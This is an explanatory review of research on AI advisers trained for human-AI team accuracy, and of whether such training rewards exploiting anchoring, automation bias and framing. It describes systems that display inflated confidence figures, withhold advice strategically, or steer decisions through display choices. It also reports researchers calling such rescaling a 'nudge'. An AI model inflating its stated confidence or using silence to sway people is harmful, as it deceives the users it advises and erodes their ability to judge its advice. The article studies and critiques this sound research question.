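# Do AI advisers trained for team accuracy learn to exploit human anchoring and automation bias?

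## What does it mean to train an AI for the accuracy of a human-AI team?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model suggests an answer and a person makes the final choice. Radiologists, baggage screeners and fraud investigators may all work this way. Engineers usually build the model to be right as often as possible on its own. Some researchers instead tune the model, or how its output is displayed, so that the person's final decisions are right as often as possible. The tuning then depends on the person's habits. Better information can raise the share of right decisions, but so can a display that uses a predictable error in how people take advice. A system exploits a bias when it gains from a response that the person would not give if they knew how the system had chosen or displayed its advice.

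### One decision, before and after advice

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which people played alongside AI teammates. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players conferred and guessed nitrogen, which is correct. The screen showed them the answers of two AI systems only after they had guessed, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence because of an arithmetic error in otherwise sound reasoning. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players could keep their guess, take an AI answer or agree on a new one. They kept nitrogen and earned the points.

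This episode illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. *Unaided accuracy* is the share of decisions that people get right without AI advice, here the share of correct first guesses. *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct after people have seen the advice or the system has withheld it. The *switch rate* is how often people who disagree with the AI adopt its answer. *Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, as the players would have done if they had switched from nitrogen to carbon. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, as they would have done if they had started with carbon and turned down a correct nitrogen. Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. As Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person may have to rely on a system they distrust, so a questionnaire about trust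 cannot replace a count of decisions.

*Complementarity* is team accuracy above that of both the person alone and the AI alone. Some simple algebra shows what it requires. Suppose that people either keep their first answer or adopt the AI's. Write *H* for unaided accuracy and *A* for the accuracy of the AI alone. Let *p* be the share of cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and *q* the share where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. If people switch at rate *s₁* in the *p* cases and *s₂* in the *q* cases, then

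team accuracy = *H* + *s₁p* − *s₂q*.

The difference *p* − *q* always equals *A* − *H*, so someone who switches at the same rate *s* whether the AI is right or wrong reaches an accuracy of *H* + *s*(*A* − *H*), which lies between *H* and *A*. The team can be more accurate than both the person and the AI only if the person switches more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people working with an AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on one task but not on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's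 own score. People would also score 69% if they switched to the AI's answer about 78% of the time without being able to tell good advice from bad.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither side proposed, a possibility the algebra leaves out. This happens, but rarely. In the trivia tournament, the teams found the correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where both the players and the AI had started out wrong.

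### Why the most accurate model may not make the best team

A better model doesn't reliably make a better team, because people often combine advice poorly. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives several reasons why people override a system that is more accurate than they are. The person who is legally and ethically responsible wants to contribute something. People act as if the system were less reliable than it is, even after seeing its record, and they dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a human. They also usually see nothing on the screen that would tell them whether a particular recommendation is bad.

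Accuracy can be the wrong target even when the person is perfectly rational. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked through a case in which someone sees a recommendation with its confidence and either accepts it or solves the problem themselves. A correct final decision earns one point, a wrong one costs *β* points, and solving costs *λ* in effort. A rational person whose own accuracy is *a* accepts the recommendation whenever its confidence is at least

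*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

A person who never errs, with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 1, accepts the AI's recommendation when its confidence is at least 75%. Below that threshold they ignore the recommendation, so its quality makes no difference to the team. Standard training still rewards improvement both above and below the threshold. Bansal and colleagues instead trained for the team's expected score, which can favour a model that makes more mistakes overall but is right on more of the cases the person will accept.

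The argument is stronger than the results. On four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital), the expected score rose on three, but the points the simulated team earned fell on all four. For the simpler of two models of hospital deaths, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the earned score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The two scores can diverge because the expected score rises with confidence in a correct answer, even when no decision changes. Earned points did rise on a synthetic dataset that Bansal and colleagues had built to match the argument. No people took part, and the calculations assume a person who has the same accuracy on every case and takes the stated confidence at face value.

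Other systems replace that ideal reasoner with a *human response model*, which is fitted to past behaviour and predicts what a person will decide after seeing a given piece of advice. Past behaviour reflects people's biases, so those biases affect the optimisation.

### How often teams beat their better member

On average, human-AI teams do not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 but scored 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

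The team's performance depended largely on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat both when the people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it, which would explain the bird and hotel review results.

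Although the average is negative, the team outperformed its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy. One experiment can supply several comparisons, and tiny gains count the same as large ones, so this does not mean that 44% of teams work.

Generative AI does not seem to have changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reviewed only generative systems and used AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. In its run of 26 October 2026, teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better member. The shortfall is based on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are dropped. Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. The direction of the shortfall is more trustworthy than its size, since it matches the earlier result from an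 almost entirely different set of studies. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

There are recent exceptions. In a stock-ordering experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people who had a conventional algorithm's recommendation, a language model that had the same recommendation, and people advised by both. The last group scored about 10% above the better of the other two. The trivia teams also beat both the players alone and the AI alone, but the question writers had looked for material on which each side could make up for the other's weaknesses, which is a favourable and perhaps unusual setting.

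The most serious challenge to the pessimistic reading is that most of these experiments never tell participants whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave this feedback in any condition. Without it, people have little chance of learning when the AI errs. When participants saw AI explanations but no outcomes, the team fell 0.31 short of its better member. When they saw both, the team gained an estimated 0.30, but this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those few studies could explain the difference. The average shortfall is probably real for the one-session, no-feedback experiments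 that dominate the literature. It is a weaker guide to how well a radiologist works with a system after using it for a year and hearing the biopsy results.

### Anchoring, automation bias and framing

Three well-known biases bear on how people take advice. *Anchoring* is adjusting too little from a value or answer seen early. In the classic demonstration, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. With an AI adviser, the early value is the AI's answer.

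*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. In two early studies described in In-Mind, faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in flight simulations, and flawed computer output led radiologists to miss cancers on mammograms.

A *framing effect* is a change in decision caused by how the same information is presented. Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When it read "400 people will die", 22% chose it. An AI adviser can likewise report the same forecast as a 10% risk of failure or a 90% chance of success.

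Anchoring and automation bias are easy to confuse because both pull the final decision towards the AI's answer, but they differ in what the person does. An anchored person may work hard on the problem and still stop too close to the starting value. This can happen even when they have no reason to trust the source of that value, as the wheel shows. In automation bias, the person expects a machine to be right and so doesn't check. This can happen even when there is no value to anchor on, as when a detector marks nothing on a scan and the reader looks no further. The remedies should differ too. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's removes the early value, but it doesn't stop them from then dropping their own answer without checking the machine's. The two biases can be impossible to tell apart in an experiment that records only final yes-or-no decisions.

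### What the system can vary

An *advice policy* is the rule that determines whether, when and in what form a system shows advice.

The confidence shown is the simplest of these. It can be a percentage or a word such as "low" or "high", and it can differ from the model's own estimate. Even a figure that matches that estimate may not help much. When players and the AI disagreed in the trivia tournament, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance.

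An adviser can vary what its explanation says, as well as whether it gives one. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. They also found that the features that won players' trust, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

An AI's answer can arrive before or after the person has formed a view. In the tournament, players had to guess first, whereas many systems show the recommendation alongside the case. A system can also withhold its advice, for instance when it predicts that the advice would mislead. Showing one more answer can do harm. When one of the two AI teammates agreed with the players' wrong guess, the players failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time.

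Finally, the designer can change who decides through *deferral*, in which the system decides some cases itself and hands the others to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an image-classification system by Hemmer and colleagues that classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the human, and otherwise passed the image to the human. The combination reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

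In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation significantly affected whether teams outperformed their better member. That result averages over many display designs, so it does not show what happens when an optimiser chooses, for each case, the display that a model of human responses predicts will lead to a correct decision.

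## How can maximising team accuracy reward the use of a human bias?

An optimiser that chooses displays needs a score for each one. If the aim is team accuracy, the score is the chance that the person ends up with the right answer. Let *x* be a case, including the person's first answer if they gave one, and let *y* be the correct answer. An advice policy *π* assigns each case a display *π*(*x*). A human response model supplies *r*(*y* | *x*, *d*), the predicted probability that the person settles on *y* after seeing display *d*. The optimiser searches for the policy that maximises

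E[*r*(*y* | *x*, *π*(*x*))],

which is the average of that probability over cases whose correct answers the designer knows.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used an objective of this kind. Their participants answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, by placing a pointer on a scale between the two answers. They then saw advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer. From these data the researchers fitted a response model in two parts, one predicting whether a person moves the pointer at all and the other how far. They froze the model and adjusted a formula that rescales the adviser's confidence until the predicted final answers scored best. The formula could change how sure the advice looked, but not which answer it recommended. (The score was cross-entropy, a standard training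 measure that also rewards confidence in the right answer.)

### Equal credit for informing and for steering

The display affects the team-accuracy score only through the person's predicted answer. Suppose a radiologist working alone would spot a certain fracture 60% of the time, and either of two displays would raise this to 80%. One display draws a box around the fracture line, and the other prints the AI's verdict in large red type. Both receive the same score, although only the first gives the radiologist anything to check.

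*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show that people can reach the same accuracy with very different judgment about when to follow an AI. The AI is right 70% of the time, and people who can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones follow half of them, which makes them right 50% of the time. One change to the display leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, and another leads them to follow 90%. Accuracy rises to 60% either way. With the first change, every recommendation they follow is correct. With the second, they override only correct recommendations, so every override is a mistake.

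Researchers often measure only the accuracy of final decisions. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count 16 studies that measure final accuracy and about five that measure accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The second measure requires people to answer before they see the advice, because otherwise researchers can't observe whether they changed their answer.

### The simplest case

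Team accuracy can rise even when people get no better at judging advice. Suppose a task has two possible answers, a person without advice is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Then the probability that only the AI is right is (1 − *h*)*a*, and the probability that only the person is right is *h*(1 − *a*).

If the person switches at the same rate *s* in both situations, the algebra given earlier reduces to

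team accuracy = *h* + *s*(*a* − *h*).

Whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, team accuracy rises with *s*. The formula doesn't include the cause of the increase, so the same rise in *s* adds the same accuracy whether the person studied the AI's track record or the designer enlarged the font.

The numbers below are made up for illustration. People working alone are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a new display raises the switch rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The last two columns show what happens if the AI's accuracy then drops to 60%, perhaps because a hospital has bought a different scanner.

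| Out of 1,000 decisions | *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.8 | *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 270 | 270 | 180 | 180 |
| … and the person switches | 135 | 216 | 90 | 144 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 70 | 70 | 280 | 280 |
| … and the person switches | 35 | 56 | 140 | 224 |
| Correct final decisions | 800 | 860 | 650 | 620 |

With the good AI, the new display raises team accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. It also reduces how often people who start out right resist wrong advice, from 50% of cases to 20%. This does little harm while wrong advice is rare, but when the AI is less accurate than the person, the same deference lowers team accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62.

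The example assumes that people keep switching at the same rate after the AI gets worse, but they might not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones. But people can only adjust if they notice the decline, and an inflated confidence figure would make it harder to notice. The formula also gives little weight to the person's own ability when *s* is high, so a loss of skill may barely show in team accuracy. When *s* is 0.8, a ten-point fall in *h* lowers team accuracy by only two points.

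Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar formula for people who see the recommendation from the start. If people follow a share *A* of the recommendations and cannot tell good ones from bad, their expected accuracy is *Aa* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*). This also rises with *A* for any AI that is better than chance. The two formulas agree exactly when *h* is 0.5, meaning the person's own answers are no better than chance. Someone with real knowledge does better than the second formula predicts, because they reach the AI's answer on their own more often when it is right. Their earlier conference paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, describes people who cannot tell good recommendations from bad as gaining accuracy by adhering "blindly".

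The objective rewards any gain in team accuracy, whether or not it comes from a bias, and good information can raise accuracy more than pushing people towards the AI's answer in every case. In the constructed example, people who always switched to the AI's answer would reach its 90% accuracy, whereas people who switched only when the AI was right would reach 97%, missing only the cases that both they and the AI got wrong. Whether an optimiser finds the better solution depends on what it can vary. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula had two adjustable parameters, and both changed only the stated confidence, so an optimiser adjusting them couldn't provide other information, such as the location of a fracture line.

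### Steering case by case

A more capable policy can raise the switch rate on some cases and lower it on others. Let *h*(*x*), *a*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) be the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the switch rate on cases of type *x*, and suppose that within each type the person still can't tell good advice from bad. Averaging over all the types gives

team accuracy = *h* + *s̄*(*a* − *h*) + Cov(*s*(*x*), *a*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)),

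where *s̄* is the average switch rate. The last term is a covariance, which is positive when people switch more on the types of case where the AI has the larger advantage.

Suppose that half of the cases are familiar, and on these people are right 95% of the time and the AI 85%. On the other half, which are unusual, people are right 45% of the time and the AI 95%. The overall averages are still 70% for people and 90% for the AI. With a switch rate of 0.5 on all cases, team accuracy is 80%. A display that lowers the rate to 0.1 on familiar cases and raises it to 0.9 on unusual ones keeps the average switch rate at 0.5 but increases team accuracy to 92%, which is higher than the AI's 90% alone.

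That is complementarity, but nobody in the example has become better at judging advice on the case in front of them. The policy determines when they should switch, and the display gets them to do it. The result and the usual measures of reliance would both still suggest that people have learned when to trust the machine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements into four outcomes, according to who was right and whether the person switched, and describes two measures of appropriate reliance: how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. If errors are independent within each type, case-by-case steering raises the first from 50% to 84% and the second from 50% to 79%. People do learn something they can use elsewhere if the display works by stating honestly that the AI is strong on unusual cases, but not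 if it works through font size.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, trained an adviser using the probability that a person would accept its answer on each case. The expected loss on a case is the loss from the AI's answer times the probability that the person accepts it, plus the loss from the person's own answer times the probability that they don't. Choosing a different classifier changes only the first term, so the best adviser minimises its errors weighted by the probability of acceptance. As in Bansal and colleagues' calculation, this need not be the classifier with the fewest errors.

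In that version, the person's tendency to accept advice is fixed for each case. In *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), it also depends on the advice's stated confidence, and training favours advice that is both accurate and "inherently convincing". Each recommendation comes from an if-then rule, and the stated confidence is the rule's actual accuracy on the training cases. Persuasiveness still affects which rules are selected, because a correct rule that fails to persuade adds nothing to team accuracy.

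Their system also charges a cost *c* every time it contradicts the person, because experts spend time and effort resolving disagreements. If a wrong decision costs 1 and the AI is right with probability *u* when the two disagree, contradicting the person pays only if

*s*(2*u* − 1) > *c*.

A designer can satisfy this condition by making the advice more accurate, which raises *u*, or more persuasive, which raises *s*. With *c* at 0.1 and *u* at 0.6, the advice is worth showing only to someone who will accept it more than half the time. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm accounts for how likely the person is to follow advice and advises only at critical moments.

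People and machines tend to find some of the same cases hard, so their errors overlap more than they would if they were independent. With a single switch rate, this overlap doesn't change team accuracy, because it removes equal numbers of cases in which only the person is right and cases in which only the AI is right. But it does change how often people abandon a correct answer. At *h* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, team accuracy is 0.86 regardless of the overlap. If the AI errs only where the person also errs, people never abandon a correct answer. If their errors never coincide, people abandon 80 correct answers in every 1,000 decisions. The highest accuracy any policy could achieve by choosing between the two answers is 90% in the first situation and 100% in the second. Measuring only team accuracy would not reveal these differences.

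### When does a gain count as exploiting a bias?

Almost any advice changes what people do, so a useful definition of exploitation has to exclude ordinary help. Under the definition given at the start, the test is whether the person would still respond in the same way if someone explained the policy to them in plain words. Three examples show how this test works.

A truthful warning passes this test. Suppose an AI often misreads blurred scans, and the system prints "often wrong on blurred images" beside those scans where a radiologist would otherwise accept bad advice. The radiologist looks again, and learning that an optimiser chose the warning for its effect gives them no reason to look less carefully. The system would fail the test if it left the warning off equally blurred scans whenever quick acceptance would raise its score. A radiologist who had seen the warning elsewhere would take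 its absence as reassurance, and would stop doing so once they learned how the system decides when to show it.

An inflated confidence figure usually sways people only because they don't know the true one. Suppose an AI is 70% confident but displays 90%, and a radiologist switches to its answer. If the radiologist would have kept their own answer on learning the true figure, the system has gained from their ignorance. Vodrahalli and colleagues explain why an optimiser might choose such a display. In a simplified version of their model, a person adopts advice only if its stated confidence exceeds their own by some margin, say ten points. Suppose the person is 80% sure of an answer that, in disagreements of this kind, is right only 30% of the time. If the AI displays its true confidence of 70%, they will keep that answer, so it can raise the team's expected accuracy by displaying 91%, which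 makes them switch to the answer that is probably right.

The researchers concede that their system "can mislead the user", but they also suggest calling the change a nudge, since people may not grasp what a confidence of 0.7 implies. That description has some merit. Someone who knows that they undervalue advice might welcome a corrected scale, much as a driver might set a clock five minutes fast, and a person who kept following the figure after learning how it was made would not count as exploited. But the formula preserves the order of the confidence levels, so a person who knew it could work backwards to the original figure. The rescaled figure therefore adds no information about the case, and its whole advantage comes from how people react to numbers. An experiment could measure whether they still react that way after being told about the rescaling.

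Withholding advice can exploit a human bias, but it does not have to. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a learned policy that gave advice only when it was likely to be useful. People advised by this policy made better predictions than people who received advice every time. Someone who knew the policy would presumably still decide for themselves when no advice appeared, so withholding advice in this way does not exploit a bias.

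Silence under Wolczynski and colleagues' cost rule is more troubling. Let the cost *c* be 0.1 again, and take a disagreement in which the AI is 80% likely to be right but the radiologist has only a 10% chance of accepting its answer. The expected benefit of showing the advice is 0.06, which is less than *c*, so the system shows nothing and avoids the cost of contradicting the radiologist. The radiologist may take the blank screen as agreement. They would be unlikely to do so if they knew it meant that they were probably wrong but unlikely to accept the advice. The researchers' evaluations use simulated decision-makers, so they can't show how real experts interpret a blank screen.

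A weakness of the test is that people who learn that software has adjusted its displays to influence them may become suspicious and reject even sound advice. Their response would then change after disclosure even though the system had not used any error in their reasoning. An experiment would need to separate this general suspicion from the effect of knowing the particular rule, for instance by telling some participants only that the display is adjusted and telling others exactly how.

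The definition also leaves open whether exploitation is wrong, since the radiologist who switched at 91% probably made the better decision. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that published definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent, concealment or harm.

### Three routes to exploitation

A designer can deliberately build an AI system to use a human bias. *BIASeD* (2022) proposes that AI systems that account for cognitive biases could collaborate with people more efficiently, and identifies 20 biases suited to this. It also acknowledges that businesses have long used such biases to manipulate customers. A designer who knows about anchoring might show the AI's answer before the case file wherever the AI is stronger, or hold it back to protect people's own judgment.

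An optimiser can also find the bias through a fitted model of how people respond to advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues' method calculates how a small change in the displayed confidence would alter the predicted final answer, then moves the display in whichever direction improves the score. If people in the data overreact to high figures, the fitted model reproduces the overreaction and the search exploits it, even if the designer has never heard of the bias. This doesn't require smooth formulas. Wolczynski and colleagues' 2024 system randomly adds and removes rules, mostly keeping the changes that lower the predicted team loss. Either kind of search can also settle on a display that works only in the model, because the model mispredicts how people would respond to it. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their approach requires an accurate model of human behaviour, and note that people may adapt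 to altered advice in ways their model doesn't capture.

The remaining route is to learn by trial and error from real outcomes. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes adaptive systems that use a model of the decision-maker from those that learn with contextual bandits. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that tries different options in different situations, records the reward from each, and gradually favours the options that earn higher rewards. Here the options are displays and the reward is a correct final decision. If red type leads to more correct decisions on some kind of case, the algorithm uses it more often for those cases. It stores only which displays worked for which kinds of case, so an engineer inspecting it would find no description of a bias.

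A policy trained for accuracy over many decisions may also gain by shaping people's habits. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI whose advice is never wrong and a person who either follows it or decides alone. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone and *s* is the probability that they follow the advice, team accuracy with advice is *h* + *s*(1 − *h*), which can't fall below *h*. Withholding advice therefore can't improve accuracy on the current decision, and can help only by changing how the person behaves later.

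Exploitation can arise by any of the three routes without anyone intending it. Even in the first, a designer may sincerely believe that users would approve. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. They identify such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward. Under the plain team-accuracy objective, every such path runs through the person's final answer, so the incentive to influence that answer is built in. The system may still not act on this incentive, and Carroll and colleagues list limited data, too little training and searches that stop at an adequate solution as possible reasons. The incentive is also weak where the system has little power to change what people do.

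## Do people decide better when the AI overstates its confidence?

Overstated confidence has helped people decide better when the AI was much more accurate than they were, but led to worse decisions when their accuracy was similar. The evidence that it helps comes mainly from 2022 experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who described them as "an initial exploration".

Besides the task on paintings, the researchers set three others: deciding which US city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and whether someone in census data had a high income. Each task had 32 questions, and participants weren't told whether their answers were right. The researchers averaged the answers of earlier participants who had worked without advice, and used the result in place of a trained AI model's advice. This advice was roughly *calibrated*, meaning answers shown with 70% confidence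 were right about 70% of the time.

### Fitting a display to a model of people

The researchers first collected 7,871 answers from 246 people who saw this unaltered advice. They used these answers to train the two parts of their response model, each a small neural network. Both networks used the person's first answer, the advice's confidence, whether the advice agreed with that answer, and personal details such as age, education and opinion of AI.

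People moved the pointer about half the time. Given one case where a person moved it and one where a person didn't, the part of the model that predicts whether people move ranked the two correctly more than 81% of the time. The part that predicts how far they move explained 73% of the variation. Someone who already agrees with the advice may move the pointer just to show more certainty, so a move doesn't necessarily mean that the person switched answers.

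In the formula that rescales the confidence, let *p* be the adviser's original confidence in the answer it recommends, and let *A* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50% and grows as *p* approaches 100%. The screen shows

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*αA* + *β*))).

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the display shows the original confidence. Raising *α* makes the displayed confidence rise faster as the original confidence rises. Raising *β* increases the displayed confidence at every value of *A*, including 0, so it can never fall below 1/(1 + exp(−*β*)), which is 73% when *β* is 1 and 88% when *β* is 2. With *α* and *β* both at 1, an original confidence of 51% is displayed as 74%.

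The predicted answers were best when *β* was large. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that advice helps people little unless it looks confident enough to make them respond.

### The gains in simulation and with people

The response model predicted that the new display would raise final accuracy by 1.9 points with advice that was 79% accurate, the actual average. The predicted gain was 0.7 points with advice that was 75% accurate and 3.1 points at 85%.

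For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new US participants per task and randomly gave each person either the original or the modified display. Accuracy improved more with the modified display on nearly all the tasks, especially paintings and cities. They then tested the modified display, without refitting it, on 50 people per task in the UK. Accuracy was 5.2 points higher overall than with the original display. When they pooled the US and UK results, a difference this large would have been unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.009). The figures for single tasks are much less certain because only about 25 people saw each display.

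| Task | People alone | Advice alone | Advice's lead | UK gain from modified display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 26.4 points | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 16.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 5.4 points | Not tested |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 8.0 points | Not tested |

The advice was more accurate than the participants on every task, so a gain was likely. By the switch-rate formula, adopting the AI's answer in another 10% of disagreements adds 2.6 points on paintings but only half a point on sarcasm, even if people can't tell good advice from bad.

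A smaller experiment on paintings suggests that this push may account for much of the gain. It compared the original and modified displays with one that showed the same near-certain confidence for every question, so people couldn't use it to tell which recommendations were safer. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original display, 28.5 with the modified one and 29.1 with the constant one. But each group had fewer than 30 people, and without the adjustment the constant display beat the original by only one point.

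Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report the human results separately for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell how many correct answers people abandoned. Their response model gives some reason for concern. It predicted that people would be most likely to move the pointer when the advice was confident and wrong, because most people start out right and a confident contradiction unsettles them.

The instructions may also have contributed to the gain. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was close to 90% accurate on the paintings and cities tasks. Participants therefore had reason to undervalue the advice, and the inflated confidence may have partly offset this. An experiment that stated the true accuracy for each task could test this explanation.

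The researchers concede that the display can mislead, and they describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use". They did not test experts, and they assumed that people would respond to advice in the same way throughout the study.

### An experiment in which overconfidence did harm

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that both overstated and understated confidence led to worse decisions. Their 126 participants identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, answering before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was always 70% accurate. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. The researchers gave participants no feedback and did not tell them how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy.

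| Average stated confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Wrongly switched | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI did persuade more people, as Vodrahalli and colleagues would predict. But people working alone got 65.1% of these photographs right, only 4.9 points below the AI, so switching to its answers indiscriminately could add at most 4.9 points. The group with calibrated confidence gained more than twice that, which means they were often switching when the AI was right and keeping their own answer when it was wrong. Overstated confidence made people worse at this. On the painting task in the 2022 study, by contrast, people could gain up to 26 points just by copying the advice, without judging when it was right.

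This difference in the AI's lead is probably the main reason the two studies disagree, but their designs also differed in other ways. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) used a model of human responses to optimise the confidence they displayed, whereas Li and colleagues (2024) made the average confidence ten points too high. Vodrahalli's participants were also told that the AI was 80% accurate, while Li's had only the confidence figures and their own impressions to judge the advice by. Only 26% of Li's participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

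In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the correct answers during ten practice questions. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and the group's rate of wrongly switching was 31.6%, compared with 41.3% in the first experiment. By the definition used here, the extra switching had depended on people not knowing how the display worked.

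But people also became more likely to reject the overconfident AI's correct advice, and their gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, about the same as before. The AI was still 70% accurate, but people trusted its predictions less, seemingly because they took the faulty confidence figures as a sign that the answers were faulty too. People received the practice feedback and the disclosure together, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's behaviour.

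### Fitting confidence to the person

Calibration may not be enough either, even for a rational person. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that higher confidence in an answer, whether the AI's or the person's own initial confidence, never makes a rational person less inclined to choose it. They prove that such a person sometimes cannot make the best decisions even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

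The made-up numbers below show how this can happen. Each combination covers a quarter of a doctor's patients, and each entry is the share of those patients who are ill.

| Doctor's first impression | AI shows 40% chance of illness | AI shows 60% chance of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Probably healthy | 0% | 80% |
| Probably ill | 80% | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the patients in its first column and 60% of those in its second are ill. The most accurate rule, diagnosing illness in the two groups where 80% are ill, is right 80% of the time. But a doctor who suspects illness would then have to drop the diagnosis when the AI's figure *rises* from 40% to 60%. A doctor who won't do this is right at most 75% of the time.

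Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence *human-aligned* if the chance of the outcome never falls when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence, or both increase. One way to do this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the screen would show 0% or 80% to a doctor who thinks the patient is healthy, and 80% or 40% to one who thinks the patient is ill. The doctor can then diagnose illness whenever the figure is above 50% and be right 80% of the time.

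This display changes with the person using it, as an exploitative one might, but each figure is accurate for the patients it describes. A doctor who learned how the system calculates the figures would have good reason to keep using them. The drawback is that the doctor must record a first impression before seeing any advice.

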